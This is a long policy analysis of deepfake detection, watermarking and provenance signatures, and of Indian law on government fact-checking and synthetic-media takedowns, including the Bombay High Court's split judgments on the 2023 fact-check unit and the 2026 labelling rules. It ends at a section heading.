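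The share of correct flags also depends on which files the certifier tests. If an official body examined only files that people had complained about, and half of those were deepfakes, 95% of the original detector's flags would be right. This is a good reason for a certifier to answer complaints rather than scan whole platforms. But some complaints will concern genuine recordings that embarrass the person complaining, and the detector would wrongly flag one in 20 of those recordings.

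A body that must rule within hours cannot check 59,000 flags by hand, which would take nearly 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. Even without a deadline, Chandra and colleagues' analysts disagreed on 6.6% of the videos and 9% of the images they double-checked, and they excluded items they could not settle. Officials in a hurry will be tempted to publish the detector's result as their own verdict. They could more safely use it to decide which files to examine first, and say openly when they don't know. The Press Information Bureau has no official verdict for "we don't know".

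### Watermarks

Watermark readers can work at false-alarm rates that are hard to achieve with detectors. In Google's SynthID, an encoder makes changes to a finished AI image that are too small for people to see. A decoder can then check any image for the pattern and read a short hidden message. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the system at a setting where the decoder wrongly finds a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked images. Google designed the mark to survive everyday changes such as compression. By May 2026 the company had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land.

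A positive result is therefore strong evidence that one of the participating companies' tools processed the file. It doesn't show how much the tool changed the file, since Google marks images that its AI has edited as well as those it has created. A genuine photograph that a newspaper brightened with AI could carry the same mark as an invented scene.

Forgers can also remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite research that did so almost perfectly with little damage to the picture, and they expect governments and organised criminals to be able to defeat any marking method.

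Most forgers don't need this skill, because they can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can skip any watermarking step the developers supply. Wan, Hunyuan and LTX, the three programs that Liu and colleagues used to animate still images, are all open-weight.

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector covers Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. An image from any other company's generator can pass it unflagged.

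Software can give wrong answers even when it uses a reliable watermark decoder. In July 2026, Lead Stories (2026) showed that Google's Gemini chatbot could miss the watermark in a watermarked video if the user had first uploaded an unmarked image in the same chat. Several of its staff reproduced the error with different files. The contradictory results on the White House's altered arrest photograph also came from a Google tool, though the cause may have been different.

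### Signed provenance data

Provenance data can describe a genuine file as well as an artificial one. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a short record of how it made or changed the file, binds the record to the file's contents, and signs it with a secret digital key. Software can then check whether the signature is valid, who signed the record and what it contains. The check fails if somebody has altered the file or the record since it was signed.

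Gowal and colleagues note that people and services often strip the signed record by accident, and anyone can remove it deliberately. OpenAI therefore puts both a signed record and a watermark in its images. On its help page, OpenAI says the record holds more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

Young and colleagues also stress that a valid signature does not make the content true, and that a viewer has to trust the signer. Someone who points a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake can get a correctly signed recording of a false event. Young and colleagues consider signatures from ordinary offline cameras too weak for high confidence, because an attacker who controls the device may be able to tamper with it. They want manufacturers to keep the signing keys in protected hardware.

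Someone can also use the marks to discredit a real picture. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who asks an AI system for a near copy of a genuine photograph. A checking tool correctly identifies the copy as AI-made, and the attacker presents that result as proof that the original is fake. A politician filmed taking a bribe could do this in minutes. Young and colleagues conclude that only a digital signature on the original can reliably protect a real image against such a claim, so a bystander whose phone doesn't sign images has little protection.

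### What a missing mark means

A photograph from an ordinary phone has no AI watermark and often no signed record. An image from an open-weight model may have neither, and a marked image can lose both after enough screenshots and reposts. An examiner who finds no mark can't tell which of these cases applies. OpenAI's documentation says to treat a "not detected" result as an absence of evidence, "not proof that the content is human-created". OpenAI's checker can't recognise the company's own images if they have lost their marks or were made before the company began adding them.

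Laws that require AI companies to mark their output, as in the European Union, will make unmarked AI files rarer. But a missing mark won't become much better evidence against deliberate forgery, because forgers can choose tools that don't add marks. An official "no AI detected" stamp would be worse than no stamp if the public took it as confirmation that the file is real.

The opposite mistake is just as harmful. If officials came to expect signed records, they might distrust genuine footage without them, and people who film abuses on old phones would suffer most. This is why Young and colleagues ask the industry to work on how it displays provenance.

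### From a probability to an official label

A forensic examiner can describe how strongly a test result supports one explanation over another. In the illustration with a million posts, the detector flags 95% of deepfakes and 5% of other posts, so a flag is 19 times as likely if the file is a deepfake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it is 950 times as likely. The probability that the file is a deepfake also depends on the other evidence. If the odds of a deepfake were 1 to 99 before the test, a flag from the first detector raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. If the odds were even, the same flag raises them to 19 to 1, or 95%. The detector's raw score differs from both the strength of the evidence and this probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the file is fake.

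An official "fake" label omits all of this, as well as the detector's threshold, which matters a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' test, at default settings, WaveRep cleared 99.5% of genuine videos but missed 88% of the fakes, while the detector FIRE labeled every video fake.

Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes matter more, and that should depend on what happens to flagged files. A platform that only adds a warning can tolerate more false alarms than a ministry that orders removal. Lin and colleagues doubt that users can calibrate these tools reliably, because the mix of fakes keeps changing and users rarely know the true answers to check them against.

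It is also unclear which files count as AI-generated. Phones increasingly use AI to sharpen and brighten ordinary pictures, and Young and colleagues expect it will be difficult to tell cosmetic changes from substantive ones. An official who was 99% sure that AI had altered a photograph would still have to decide whether to call it AI-generated.

### The tools governments are building

India is paying for its own detectors. The government's IndiaAI Mission selected five projects on safe AI from more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras are developing Saakshya, a system for "deepfake detection and governance" that combines several AI agents with a search of reference documents. IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service are developing AI Vishleshak to detect audio and video deepfakes and forged signatures.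 IIT Kharagpur is working on a real-time detector for cloned voices, according to The Tribune.

AI Vishleshak looks more promising for official findings because a forensic laboratory is a partner and the developers aim for results that an examiner can explain. Before any ministry relied on it, the government would need to publish how often it wrongly flags genuine recordings, in each major Indian language and after several rounds of reposting.

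Singapore started earlier, launching the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) in 2024. It committed S$50 million (US$37 million) to the centre over five years, according to Thian in *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*, and a government research agency hosts it. *Free tool to counter deepfake content to launch in 2026* (Koh, 2025) describes plans for one of the centre's first products, Provo, which lets publishers attach provenance labels to images and videos and lets readers inspect them in a browser. Provo relies on honest publishers to label their work, so the state doesn't have to judge a stranger's file.

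SICW's *Deep Truth* (2025) describes a 2025 conference session with the CATOS director where researchers presented deepfake detection together with automatic fact-checking. Having both may be convenient for investigators, but showing both results on one dashboard could encourage officials to treat "AI-generated" and "false" as the same finding.

Singapore's officials already use a detector called INDEPTH, which examines audio, video and images for signs of manipulation. GovTech, the state technology agency, built it and deployed it during the 2025 general election to support a law against digitally manipulated depictions of candidates. An election is a favourable setting because a candidate can say whether a depicted event happened. GovTech's *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility* (2026) describes the tool as a way to sort suspicious content quickly and acknowledges that no system can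 catch every forgery in real time.

Police need to do more than sort files. HTX, the government agency that develops technology for the Singapore police, reports that an examiner seconded to the force argued at an Interpol conference for methods that others can explain and reproduce.

Young and colleagues advise giving detection tools only to trusted partners and withholding the confidence scores, since a forger who can see the scores can adjust a fake until it passes. But a person whose video the state has declared AI-generated needs those scores, and the tool's error rates, to contest the finding. A government could let a court-appointed expert test the tool in confidence. If it refuses, that person can dispute the finding only with outside evidence, such as the original file or another witness's recording.

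## India's fact-check unit and the judgments on it

To contest an official finding that their post is false, people need to know the basis for it. India's rule of 6 April 2023 gave them no right to that information and no hearing. Three judges of the Bombay High Court considered the rule in 2024. Patel and Atul Chandurkar found it unconstitutional, while Gokhale (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters*, would have upheld it.

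### How the rule worked

India's central government regulates platforms through rules it issued in 2021 under the Information Technology Act. To keep its safe harbour, a platform must act against the kinds of content the rules list, from pornography to copyright infringement. Rule 3(1)(b)(v) covers deceptive material. At first, platforms only had to tell users in their terms of service not to post it. From October 2022 they also had to make "reasonable efforts" to keep it off their services. The April 2023 amendment extended the rule to information about "any business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading".

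If a newspaper posts a story that the railway ministry has understated the cost of a new line, the unit can compare the story with the ministry's figures and identify it as misleading. The unit does not have to contact the newspaper, give reasons or publish the figures. Every platform carrying the story must then make reasonable efforts to remove it and stop users from sharing it. Under Rule 7, a platform that fails to do so loses its safe harbour and can face prosecution. A platform that voluntarily removes listed content does not endanger its immunity.

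The newspaper could complain to the platform's grievance officer and then appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. Patel pointed out that the officer would not have the material the unit had acted on. The central government also appoints all three members of the committee, although two must be independent.

Much of the case concerned whether a platform could leave a story up without penalty if it decided that the unit was wrong. Patel found nothing in the rule that allowed this. Mehta, for the government, argued that the unit would only "detect" falsehoods and that the courts would settle any dispute. Gokhale agreed with him. In her view, the unit was one more complainant that would speak for all the ministries, and platforms would handle its reports under their existing policies.

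Gokhale noted that ministries could already report posts as ordinary users. So on her reading, the amendment gave platforms a single point of contact and added nothing to their duties. Such a rule would be harmless, but it is hard to see why the government would need to mention safe harbour to create it.

### The case from 2023 to 2026

Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines each challenged the amendment, and an association of news broadcasters joined them late. While the case was pending, the government undertook not to set up the unit. Patel and Gokhale split on 31 January 2024, so the case went to Chandurkar as a third judge. In March he declined to keep the unit on hold while he considered the case.

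On 20 March 2024, a month before voting began in a general election, the government named the Press Information Bureau's existing fact-checkers as the unit. The Supreme Court stayed the notification the next day because the challenge raised serious constitutional questions.

Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September 2024, and on 26 September the High Court formally struck down the amendment by two votes to one. Chandurkar joined the Supreme Court in 2025. On 10 March 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but did not revive the rule. It had not decided the appeal by early December 2026.

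### "Knowingly and intentionally"

Before the 2023 amendment, the clause on false content covered only what a user "knowingly and intentionally communicates". The judges disagreed about whether those words also limited the category the amendment added. If they did, the clause would not cover a journalist's honest mistake about a ministry. Otherwise, the unit's finding alone would bring the mistake under the clause.

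The government took conflicting positions on whether the rule covered falsehoods spread unintentionally. In a June 2023 affidavit, it said the rule caught only falsehoods that users had knowingly or intentionally communicated. In its written submissions that September, it relied on the Press Information Bureau's definition of "fake", which covers content that people spread "intentionally or unintentionally".

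Patel held that a user's knowledge was irrelevant. He relied partly on the word "or", which he read as introducing a separate category with its own conditions. He also argued that requiring knowledge would be absurd, since every user would deny knowing that the content was false and no platform would ever have to act. He added that it would make the amendment redundant, because the existing clause already covered anything a user knew to be patently false, including falsehoods about the government.

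Gokhale interpreted the new category as subject to the knowledge requirement, so in her view a platform lost immunity only if it made no reasonable effort and the user had deliberately shared something they knew to be false.

The clause refers to information that "is patently false" or "is identified as fake", and its grammar doesn't settle whether "knowingly and intentionally" applies to both, though a reader could naturally take it that way. Patel's redundancy argument isn't conclusive either, because an official finding could have replaced the platform's own judgement of falsity while leaving knowledge as a separate condition.

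The stronger objection to Gokhale's reading is practical, because a platform cannot know what a user believed when they posted the railway story. It would have to guess, at the risk of losing its immunity, and the government had argued in its submissions that intention did not matter.

### The offer of a disclaimer

Mehta also suggested that a platform could leave a flagged post up if it attached a disclaimer. He was asking the court to "read down" the rule, which means interpreting it narrowly enough to uphold it. Indian courts do this readily, but they may not rewrite the law.

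Gokhale accepted the suggestion. She held that a disclaimer was a "reasonable effort" and that the rule did not exclude options other than removal. Platforms already responded to complaints with warnings and cautions under their own policies. She found the challengers' refusal to accept the offer "incomprehensible".

Patel was surprised that the government had offered to let platforms keep a post up with a disclaimer. The rule required efforts "to not host, display, upload, modify, publish", and a platform that adds a disclaimer is still hosting the post. He thought the rule said "reasonable efforts" because no platform can find every forwarded copy of a post, and that the phrase gave platforms no choice about the copies they had found. He added that the offer contradicted the government's argument about knowledge, because if the rule covered only deliberate lies, a platform would have nothing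 to disclaim. Chandurkar also held that neither a narrower interpretation nor a government concession could save the rule.

The rule's wording better supports Patel's side of this argument. The government, which issued the rule, could have settled the matter by adding a sentence that made a disclaimer sufficient. It still had not changed the wording when it named the unit, almost six months after the hearings ended in September 2023. A promise in court would have done little to reassure a platform that a later government, or a private litigant, accused of breaking the rule as written.

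### Whether officials can find that something is false

Gokhale gave "fake", "false" and "misleading" their ordinary meanings, as Mehta had urged, citing several dictionaries. Patel thought the government's case on this point was confused, because the same written submissions argued both that the terms were capable of "mathematical precision" and that nobody could define them but everyone would recognise a falsehood, like an elephant, on seeing it.

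Patel's most useful argument comes from the Evidence Act of 1872, which governed Indian trials when he wrote. The statute that replaced it in July 2024 keeps the same terms. A court treats a fact as proved if it believes the fact exists, or thinks this so probable that a prudent person would act on it. The fact is disproved if the court believes to the same degree that it does not exist. Otherwise it is "not proved". Patel called this last category the most telling, because a court may not have enough evidence to believe either way.

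The Press Information Bureau, for example, called Caravan's report about the meetings of India's Covid task force baseless. Without the minutes, a court might well have found the claim not proved. Patel quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who complains in *Proof* (2022) that commentators often treat a lack of evidence for a statement as evidence that it is false.

Patel also asked which claim a unit would be ruling on. He imagined newspapers reporting that a foreign publication had accused an Indian company of manipulating its share price, and the government calling the story false. The newspapers would be right that the accusation had been made, whether or not it was true. The rule did not require the unit to specify whether it was calling the report or the accusation false.

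Elsewhere Patel goes too far. He writes that truth "is indeterminate" and that history offers few absolute truths. If that were a reason to forbid rulings that a statement is false, judges could not decide defamation or fraud cases. He accepts that they can, because courts weigh evidence under rules that both sides know, and he accepts that some statements are plainly true or false. His real objection is that the unit would decide without a hearing, a stated standard of proof or the option of declaring a claim not proved. A government could fix all of these procedural flaws.

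Patel also drew on *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), a paper by the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote. Habgood-Coote argues that people's ability to learn from recordings depends heavily on social norms about how others make and share them, so convincing fakes are less of a threat than they seem. He adds that people have manipulated photographs since photography began, and that commentators have focused on technical remedies for a largely social problem. Patel used the paper to question the government's claim of an emergency. He wrote that Mehta had shown the court many fakes but no material showing that they endangered the public or the nation.

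The paper gives that conclusion only modest support. Habgood-Coote says he is not arguing that deepfakes are harmless. His criticism of technical remedies applies more to detection software than to a fact-checking office, which is a social institution. Someone who wanted the state to enforce better norms for sharing images could also cite him. Patel's argument from evidence law doesn't depend on how good deepfakes are, so better video generators haven't weakened it.

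### The permitted grounds for restricting speech

Article 19(1)(a) of India's constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to impose "reasonable restrictions" on that freedom by law on certain grounds. These are India's sovereignty and territorial integrity, national security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency, morality, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to commit an offence. The list does not include falsehood or the public interest.

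Patel and Chandurkar both treated the list as exhaustive. A majority of the Supreme Court had held that it was in *Kaushal Kishor v State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), and Patel noted that the government had argued for this in that case. Falsehood alone therefore cannot justify a restriction. Patel accepted that fake news calling for an insurrection or communal violence might fall under public order, but the rule applied to anything false about government business, whether or not it endangered anybody.

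The government's alternative argument was that citizens have a right to true and accurate information, which the state must secure. Chandurkar rejected this, holding that freedom of speech includes no "right to the truth" for the state to enforce. Patel thought it was not the government's job "to keep citizens from falling into error", and that every citizen had a duty to keep the government from error.

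Gokhale reached the opposite result by way of *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*, the Supreme Court's leading decision on online speech, from 2015. That judgment did three things that matter here:

- It struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which made it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to send messages that were "grossly offensive" or that the sender knew to be false and meant to cause annoyance. The court found the section vague and so broad that almost any opinion could fall within it.
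- It upheld section 69A, under which the government can order content blocked, because of the safeguards attached. The grounds track Article 19(2), officials must record reasons and try to identify the person who posted the content, a committee examines each request, and a review committee can reverse the order.
- It narrowed section 79(3)(b), so that a platform loses immunity for ignoring a court order or government notice only if the content falls within Article 19(2). Otherwise, the court reasoned, platforms would have to judge the merits of millions of requests.

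Gokhale held that this last limit also applied to the 2023 rule, so a platform would lose its immunity only over content that the state could constitutionally restrict. She added that any platform choosing to block content would have to follow section 69A's safeguards.

Neither step is convincing. The 2023 rule worked through a different part of section 79, the due diligence condition, and its wording had no link to Article 19(2). If a court supplied the link, each platform would have to decide whether a false story about a railway endangered public order, which is the kind of judgement that *Shreya Singhal* relieved platforms of making. The safeguards under section 69A, which include review by a committee, apply when officials order a block, but not when a platform deletes a post to protect itself.

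Patel saw that as the central defect, because the rule would get content removed without any of the procedure that had persuaded the Supreme Court to uphold section 69A. For the same reason, he held that the government had exceeded its powers under the act, which let it write guidelines for platforms but not create a new way of removing speech.

The government gave serious examples, which Gokhale records. Pictures of the Syrian civil war had circulated as scenes from Kashmir. An old video from Myanmar had circulated as the killing of a woman during communal violence in an Indian state, and tensions had flared. Falsehoods like these threaten public order, but section 69A already let the government block them. The rule was also much better suited to stories about ministries than to falsehoods of this kind. India's constitution gives policing and public order mainly to the states, so a false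 story about a local killing would often not concern "any business of the Central Government".

### The government as judge in its own cause

Article 14 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law, and Indian courts also use it to strike down arbitrary procedures. Fair procedure requires that nobody judge a case in which they are a party. Patel found that the rule broke this principle because the central government's own unit would decide what was false about the central government. He was also troubled that the rule provided no guidelines or hearing and did not require evidence to be disclosed or reasons to be given. Chandurkar agreed that the government had made itself the judge in its own case.

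Gokhale gave three replies to the objection that the unit would be biased. First, people who check claims about the government need access to its records, so they will naturally be insiders. Second, the Supreme Court has held that officials are not biased merely because the government appointed them, and she cited a case about the estate officers who decide on evictions from public property. Third, the government had not yet set up the unit and nobody knew how it would work, so a challenge based on fear of bias was premature. A person who met actual bias could go to court.

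She compared the unit with estate officers, but the law on public property requires an estate officer to give the occupant notice and a chance to object, and the occupant can appeal to a district judge. The 2023 rule had no equivalent safeguards.

The personal fairness of the unit's staff also matters less than either side assumed. The government told the court that the unit would compare online claims with the evidence "on record with the Government". An honest official applying that standard would mark a story false whenever it contradicted a ministry's file, even if the file was wrong. The bureau had reached its verdict on the Aadhaar story this way, relying on a ministry's tweet.

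Gokhale's point about timing deserved more attention than it got, because courts are right to be wary of striking down a law on the ground that somebody might abuse it. Mehta stressed that no challenger had suffered any action, and that nobody had shown that the bureau's existing fact checks had silenced them. Patel replied that *Shreya Singhal* had looked at the likely future effect of a law on speech, and that people need not wait until they lose their rights. His reply is persuasive where the defect is in the text, as with the lack of a hearing, which was already certain in January 2024, whoever the government might appoint. Seven weeks later the government chose the bureau, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the staff.

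Patel also objected on grounds of equality. Indian law allows the state to treat groups differently if there is an intelligible difference between them and that difference bears a rational relation to the law's purpose. He found no such difference here. The State Bank of India and the 28 state governments also know their own business best, yet none of them could have stories about themselves removed on their own word. He saw no reason why deepfakes about the central government should enjoy "greater protection than deepfakes about film actors or cricket stars". The government already had the loudest voice in the country and could use it to reply.

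### Print and digital

The Editors Guild's lawyer, Shadan Farasat, proposed testing the rule by asking whether the government could apply it to a newspaper. It could not. The rule did not cover a printed story questioning the official count of Covid deaths, but the unit could have the same words removed from the newspaper's social media page. Patel and Chandurkar both found that this discriminated between identical statements. Patel added that it interfered with the right under Article 19(1)(g) to practise a profession, because publishers now depend on social media to reach readers.

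Mehta answered that online content is anonymous and travels further and faster than print. This is true, and it can justify some rules that apply only online, such as Section 69A, which the Supreme Court upheld. Farasat's test also has little force against a rule about deepfakes, because a forged video can't be printed. The test worked against the 2023 rule because that rule covered every kind of content, including written journalism.

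### Would a redesigned unit survive?

A government that still wanted a fact-check unit could answer some of the judges' objections by changing the unit's subject matter, staff or powers.

A unit limited to deepfakes would have a much less vague remit. Whether somebody has fabricated a video of a minister is a narrower question than whether a story is misleading, and the unit would not cover criticism of official statistics. But a deepfake does not automatically fall under the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2). One that shows a minister calling for a massacre could fall under incitement or public order, and one that shows him taking a bribe could fall under defamation, but one that shows the prime minister singing would normally fall under none of them. By Patel's reasoning, the unit would also have to protect actors and cricketers as well as ministers. A law that covered everybody's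 deepfakes and allowed removal only for harms listed in Article 19(2) would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, while a law against all deepfakes of the government would probably be struck down.

Independent staff would meet the objection that the government judges its own cause, provided the government did not control their appointment, budget or sources. That would not be enough, because Patel found it unthinkable that any single body, "be it the government or anyone else", should identify falsehoods unilaterally. An independent unit would still need to hear the person who posted the content, disclose its evidence and give reasons. Even if it did so fairly, falsehood would still not be a permitted ground for removal.

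A unit that could only label content is the most promising of the three, but the judgments do not settle whether it would be lawful. Patel rejected the disclaimer because the rule did not provide for one, and he did not decide whether a rule that did would be valid. Some of his reasoning favours such a rule. He held that the government may counter any content as strongly as it wishes, and a label leaves the original post available for readers to judge. But he also doubted that the state could compel "a particular form of content and expression", and a platform required to label a journalist's work "fake" is arguably being compelled in this way.

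The outcome would probably depend on proportionality, the test of whether a restriction on a right has a proper aim, is suited to it, is necessary and does no more harm than good. Patel found that the 2023 rule failed every part of the version Indian courts use, largely because the Press Information Bureau could already publish corrections without forcing anybody to remove anything. He did not consider that a label on the post itself, unlike a separate correction, reaches the people who see the forgery. A government could therefore make a better case that a mandatory label is necessary than that removal is. That case would be weak if the label were a bare "fake" from an office that reports to the government's spokesperson, and stronger if the label linked to a document that readers could check and the author could reply to.

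Patel and Chandurkar both held that the amendment went beyond what section 79 allows, so none of these units could rest on the same legal basis as the old one. The government would need a new act of Parliament, which would at least mean a public debate about the unit's powers. This assumes that the Supreme Court agrees with the majority. If it prefers Gokhale's reading, the original rule could return, with the court adding a disclaimer and a requirement of knowledge.

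### What the ruling left in place

Some critics of the rule wanted more than the judgment gave them. Mishi Choudhary holds that governments should never check facts, but the judgment leaves the Press Information Bureau free to call any story fake. Kamra's lawyer, Navroz Seervai, relied on American cases to argue that free speech protects even deliberate lies unless they cause a recognised harm. Patel declined to decide that point and stressed that he was not finding any right to spread fake news or deepfakes. He said only that the state could not identify them on its own authority.

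The October 2022 wording also survived, because the challengers in this case had not contested it. Platforms must still make reasonable efforts to stop users from knowingly sharing content that is "patently false and untrue or misleading in nature". "Misleading" is no clearer here than in the part the court struck down. No official decides which content meets that description, which removes the conflict of interest, but a cautious platform can delete a post under this clause without hearing from its author.

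The government kept its other means of getting content removed, including takedown notices under section 79(3)(b). Kamra has gone back to the Bombay High Court to challenge Sahyog, the government's portal for sending such notices. *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the court adjourned that case on 11 September 2026 without setting a new date.

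## India's labelling and takedown rules of 2026

While its appeal over the fact-check unit was pending, India's government amended its rules for platforms again. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified the amendment on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. Platforms must now label realistic synthetic media, but no official decides whether the content is true. They must also remove unlawful content, whether or not AI made it, within three hours of a court order or official notice, down from 36.

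### What counts as synthetic

The rules regulate "synthetically generated information". The definition, quoted in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026), covers audio, images and video made or altered by computer so that they appear authentic and show a person or event that viewers are likely to take for real. It doesn't mention AI, so a photograph spliced in ordinary editing software also counts. A cartoon doesn't count, because nobody would mistake it for a recording. The definition also excludes AI-generated text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* points out, so a fabricated news story needs no label.

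Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) lists three exclusions:

- good-faith editing and technical correction, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression
- documents, presentations and teaching materials that do not result in a false record
- the use of a computer solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or discoverability, without altering the substance

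These exclusions avoid some of the problems of requiring a label whenever AI is used. A newspaper can brighten a photograph with AI without labelling it, and a faithfully dubbed speech would probably not need a label either. But somebody has to compare the dubbed speech with the original to judge whether it is faithful, so the decision to label can depend on what the content means as well as how it was made.

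### The label and the metadata

MeitY's draft of October 2025 would have required a label covering at least 10% of the surface of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to the intellectual property consultancy IIPRD. The ministry dropped this requirement. The notified clause, quoted in Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026), requires labelling "in a manner that ensures prominent visibility" and gives no size. Film-makers avoid a large mandatory label on their work, but platforms have to guess how small a label can be and still count as prominent.

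Where technically feasible, platforms that help users make or share synthetic media must also embed permanent metadata in the file, including a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

The human rights organisation WITNESS, which trains people to document abuses on video, objects that the identifier points to the platform's own system and does not record how the file was made or edited. In *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), it gives the example of a journalist who uses AI for translation, whose work would be permanently tied to a platform with no record of what the AI did. The exclusion for translation probably covers that journalist, so the example is weak. The objection still holds for a documentary that uses AI to disguise a witness's face, since viewers would learn that the film was synthetic but not which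 part.

The rules don't require an open standard such as C2PA's signed records, so one platform may be unable to read another's metadata. They also don't require a signature that would reveal tampering.

### Platforms as certifiers

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India have the heaviest duties. They must ask each user to declare whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer before publication, and label anything the declaration or the check confirms as synthetic. Declarations make it easy to identify synthetic uploads from honest users, but forgers will answer no, so the system depends on detectors to catch their uploads, where detectors are least reliable.

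A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic media, or fails to act on it, risks its safe harbour. It faces no comparable penalty for labelling genuine footage as synthetic, so a cautious platform will set its detector to flag too much. The rules ask only for reasonable and proportionate measures, which should protect a platform that misses a good forgery but does not help a bystander whose real video of a police beating is labelled synthetic. WITNESS found no requirement that platforms tell users about such decisions or let them object.

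Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* describes how AI detection can go wrong, using the example of an authentic photograph of a Tehran protest that somebody had put through an editing tool. With no record of the original or the edits, the detection result was used against the protesters.

Labelling is only for synthetic media that the rules permit. Platforms must use technical measures to prevent several other kinds, including sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents and content about obtaining weapons. The prohibited category most important for this report is synthetic media that "falsely depicts or portrays a natural person or real-world event" in a way that is likely to deceive.

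For this category, a platform has to decide whether the depicted event happened. A detector can't show that, and the platform usually has no other way to know.

The category avoids some of the defects that led the Bombay High Court to strike down the 2023 rule. It protects actors and cricketers as well as ministers, it does not cover written journalism, and no government office decides what falls within it. But it requires no harm beyond likely deception, and deception is not among the grounds on which India's constitution lets the state restrict speech. Nanda objects that a realistic picture can be art or satire, and that courts in celebrity deepfake cases usually look for some harm. A clear label might protect a satirist, since a viewer who reads it is unlikely to be deceived, but a platform that screens uploads automatically may never consider whether they are satire.

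A satirist who posts under a pseudonym also risks being identified. If someone breaks the synthetic media rules, a platform may, in accordance with applicable law, disclose their identity to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one. WITNESS wants a judge to authorise any disclosure first, because someone could unmask a journalist by falsely claiming to be a victim. The ministry added the disclosure provision after the public consultation had closed.

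### The path of a takedown notice

Officials can also issue takedown notices under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), in force since November 2025, set the procedure for these notices, and the 2026 amendment shortened the deadline.

If the railway ministry wants a video of a crush at a station removed, the notice must come from an officer the government has authorised. The officer must be at least a joint secretary, a senior civil service grade, or a director if the body has no joint secretary. Police officers must be at least deputy inspectors general. The written notice must cite the legal provision, describe the unlawful act and give the exact web address. State governments can also authorise officers.

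An authorisation can be narrow. In May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its joint secretary for films to send notices about one kind of unlawful material under the Cinematograph Act. The joint secretary could not use that authorisation against a story about trains.

Officials typically send the notice through Sahyog, a home ministry portal that connects them with platforms. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) describes the October 2025 amendment as formalising the portal, although the amendment does not name it. Once notified, the platform has three hours to remove the video. Every month, an official of at least secretary rank, the top grade in a ministry, reviews whether the notices were necessary and proportionate.

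The platform, the issuing officer and the reviewing secretary see the notice. The rule does not require anyone to inform the person who posted the video, or to publish the notice. It has no procedure for restoring a post if the reviewer, who belongs to the same government as the officer, disagrees with the officer. By contrast, the blocking procedure under section 69A has safeguards for the author and a way to reverse an order.

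A platform can contest the notice by going to court, as X did, or by leaving the video up and defending itself if sued or prosecuted. The person who posted the video can also petition a High Court, but only after learning that a notice exists. If the platform says only that the post is unavailable in India, the poster may not know whether an official, a private complainant or the platform's own software was responsible.

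In three hours, a platform can check that the notice has the right signature and a working link, but it can hardly find out whether the story is true, especially if the author is asleep and can't respond. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argues that the deadline keeps the form of a notice system while fundamentally changing how enforcement works. WITNESS accepts the need for urgency with child abuse material and intimate images, since every viewing adds to the harm, but objects to applying the same deadline to allegations of defamation.

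People can also get some content removed without involving an official. Platforms must act within two hours on complaints about intimate images and electronic impersonation, including morphed pictures. This helps a student whose face somebody has put on a pornographic image. But a politician filmed taking a bribe could use the same channel to claim that the recording is morphed, and the platform would have two hours to work out whether that was true.

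### How officials have used the notices

No public register lists the notices, so the figures come mainly from litigation and information requests. Reuters examined X's court filings in September 2025 and found that officials had told the company to remove about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025. More than 70% of the demands came from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, the home ministry agency that built Sahyog. The Indian Express reported that officials had sent 130 notices through the portal to other companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, between October 2024 and early April 2025. The two totals can't be compared directly, because a single notice can list many posts.

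Some of the demands in the filings concerned fabricated content. Others covered cartoons that mocked Prime Minister Modi or local politicians, and press reports of a deadly stampede at New Delhi railway station in February 2025. The filings show that officials sent notices about accurate news of the railways' failure to keep passengers safe. X was suing the government and had reason to present the worst examples to the court, so the filings don't establish what share of notices targeted legitimate speech.

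All of these notices also predate the requirements on rank, reasons and monthly review. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) presents those requirements as safeguards that make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable". They are improvements, because a joint secretary who has to cite a statute will probably send fewer careless notices than a junior officer who doesn't. But it is hard to call removal transparent when neither the author nor the public sees the notice. Publishing the monthly reviews, with the number of notices withdrawn, would take little effort and would let outsiders judge whether the reviews change anything.

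The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, expects Sahyog to become "the primary censorship tool", as Human Rights Watch reports.

### Whether "false" has come back

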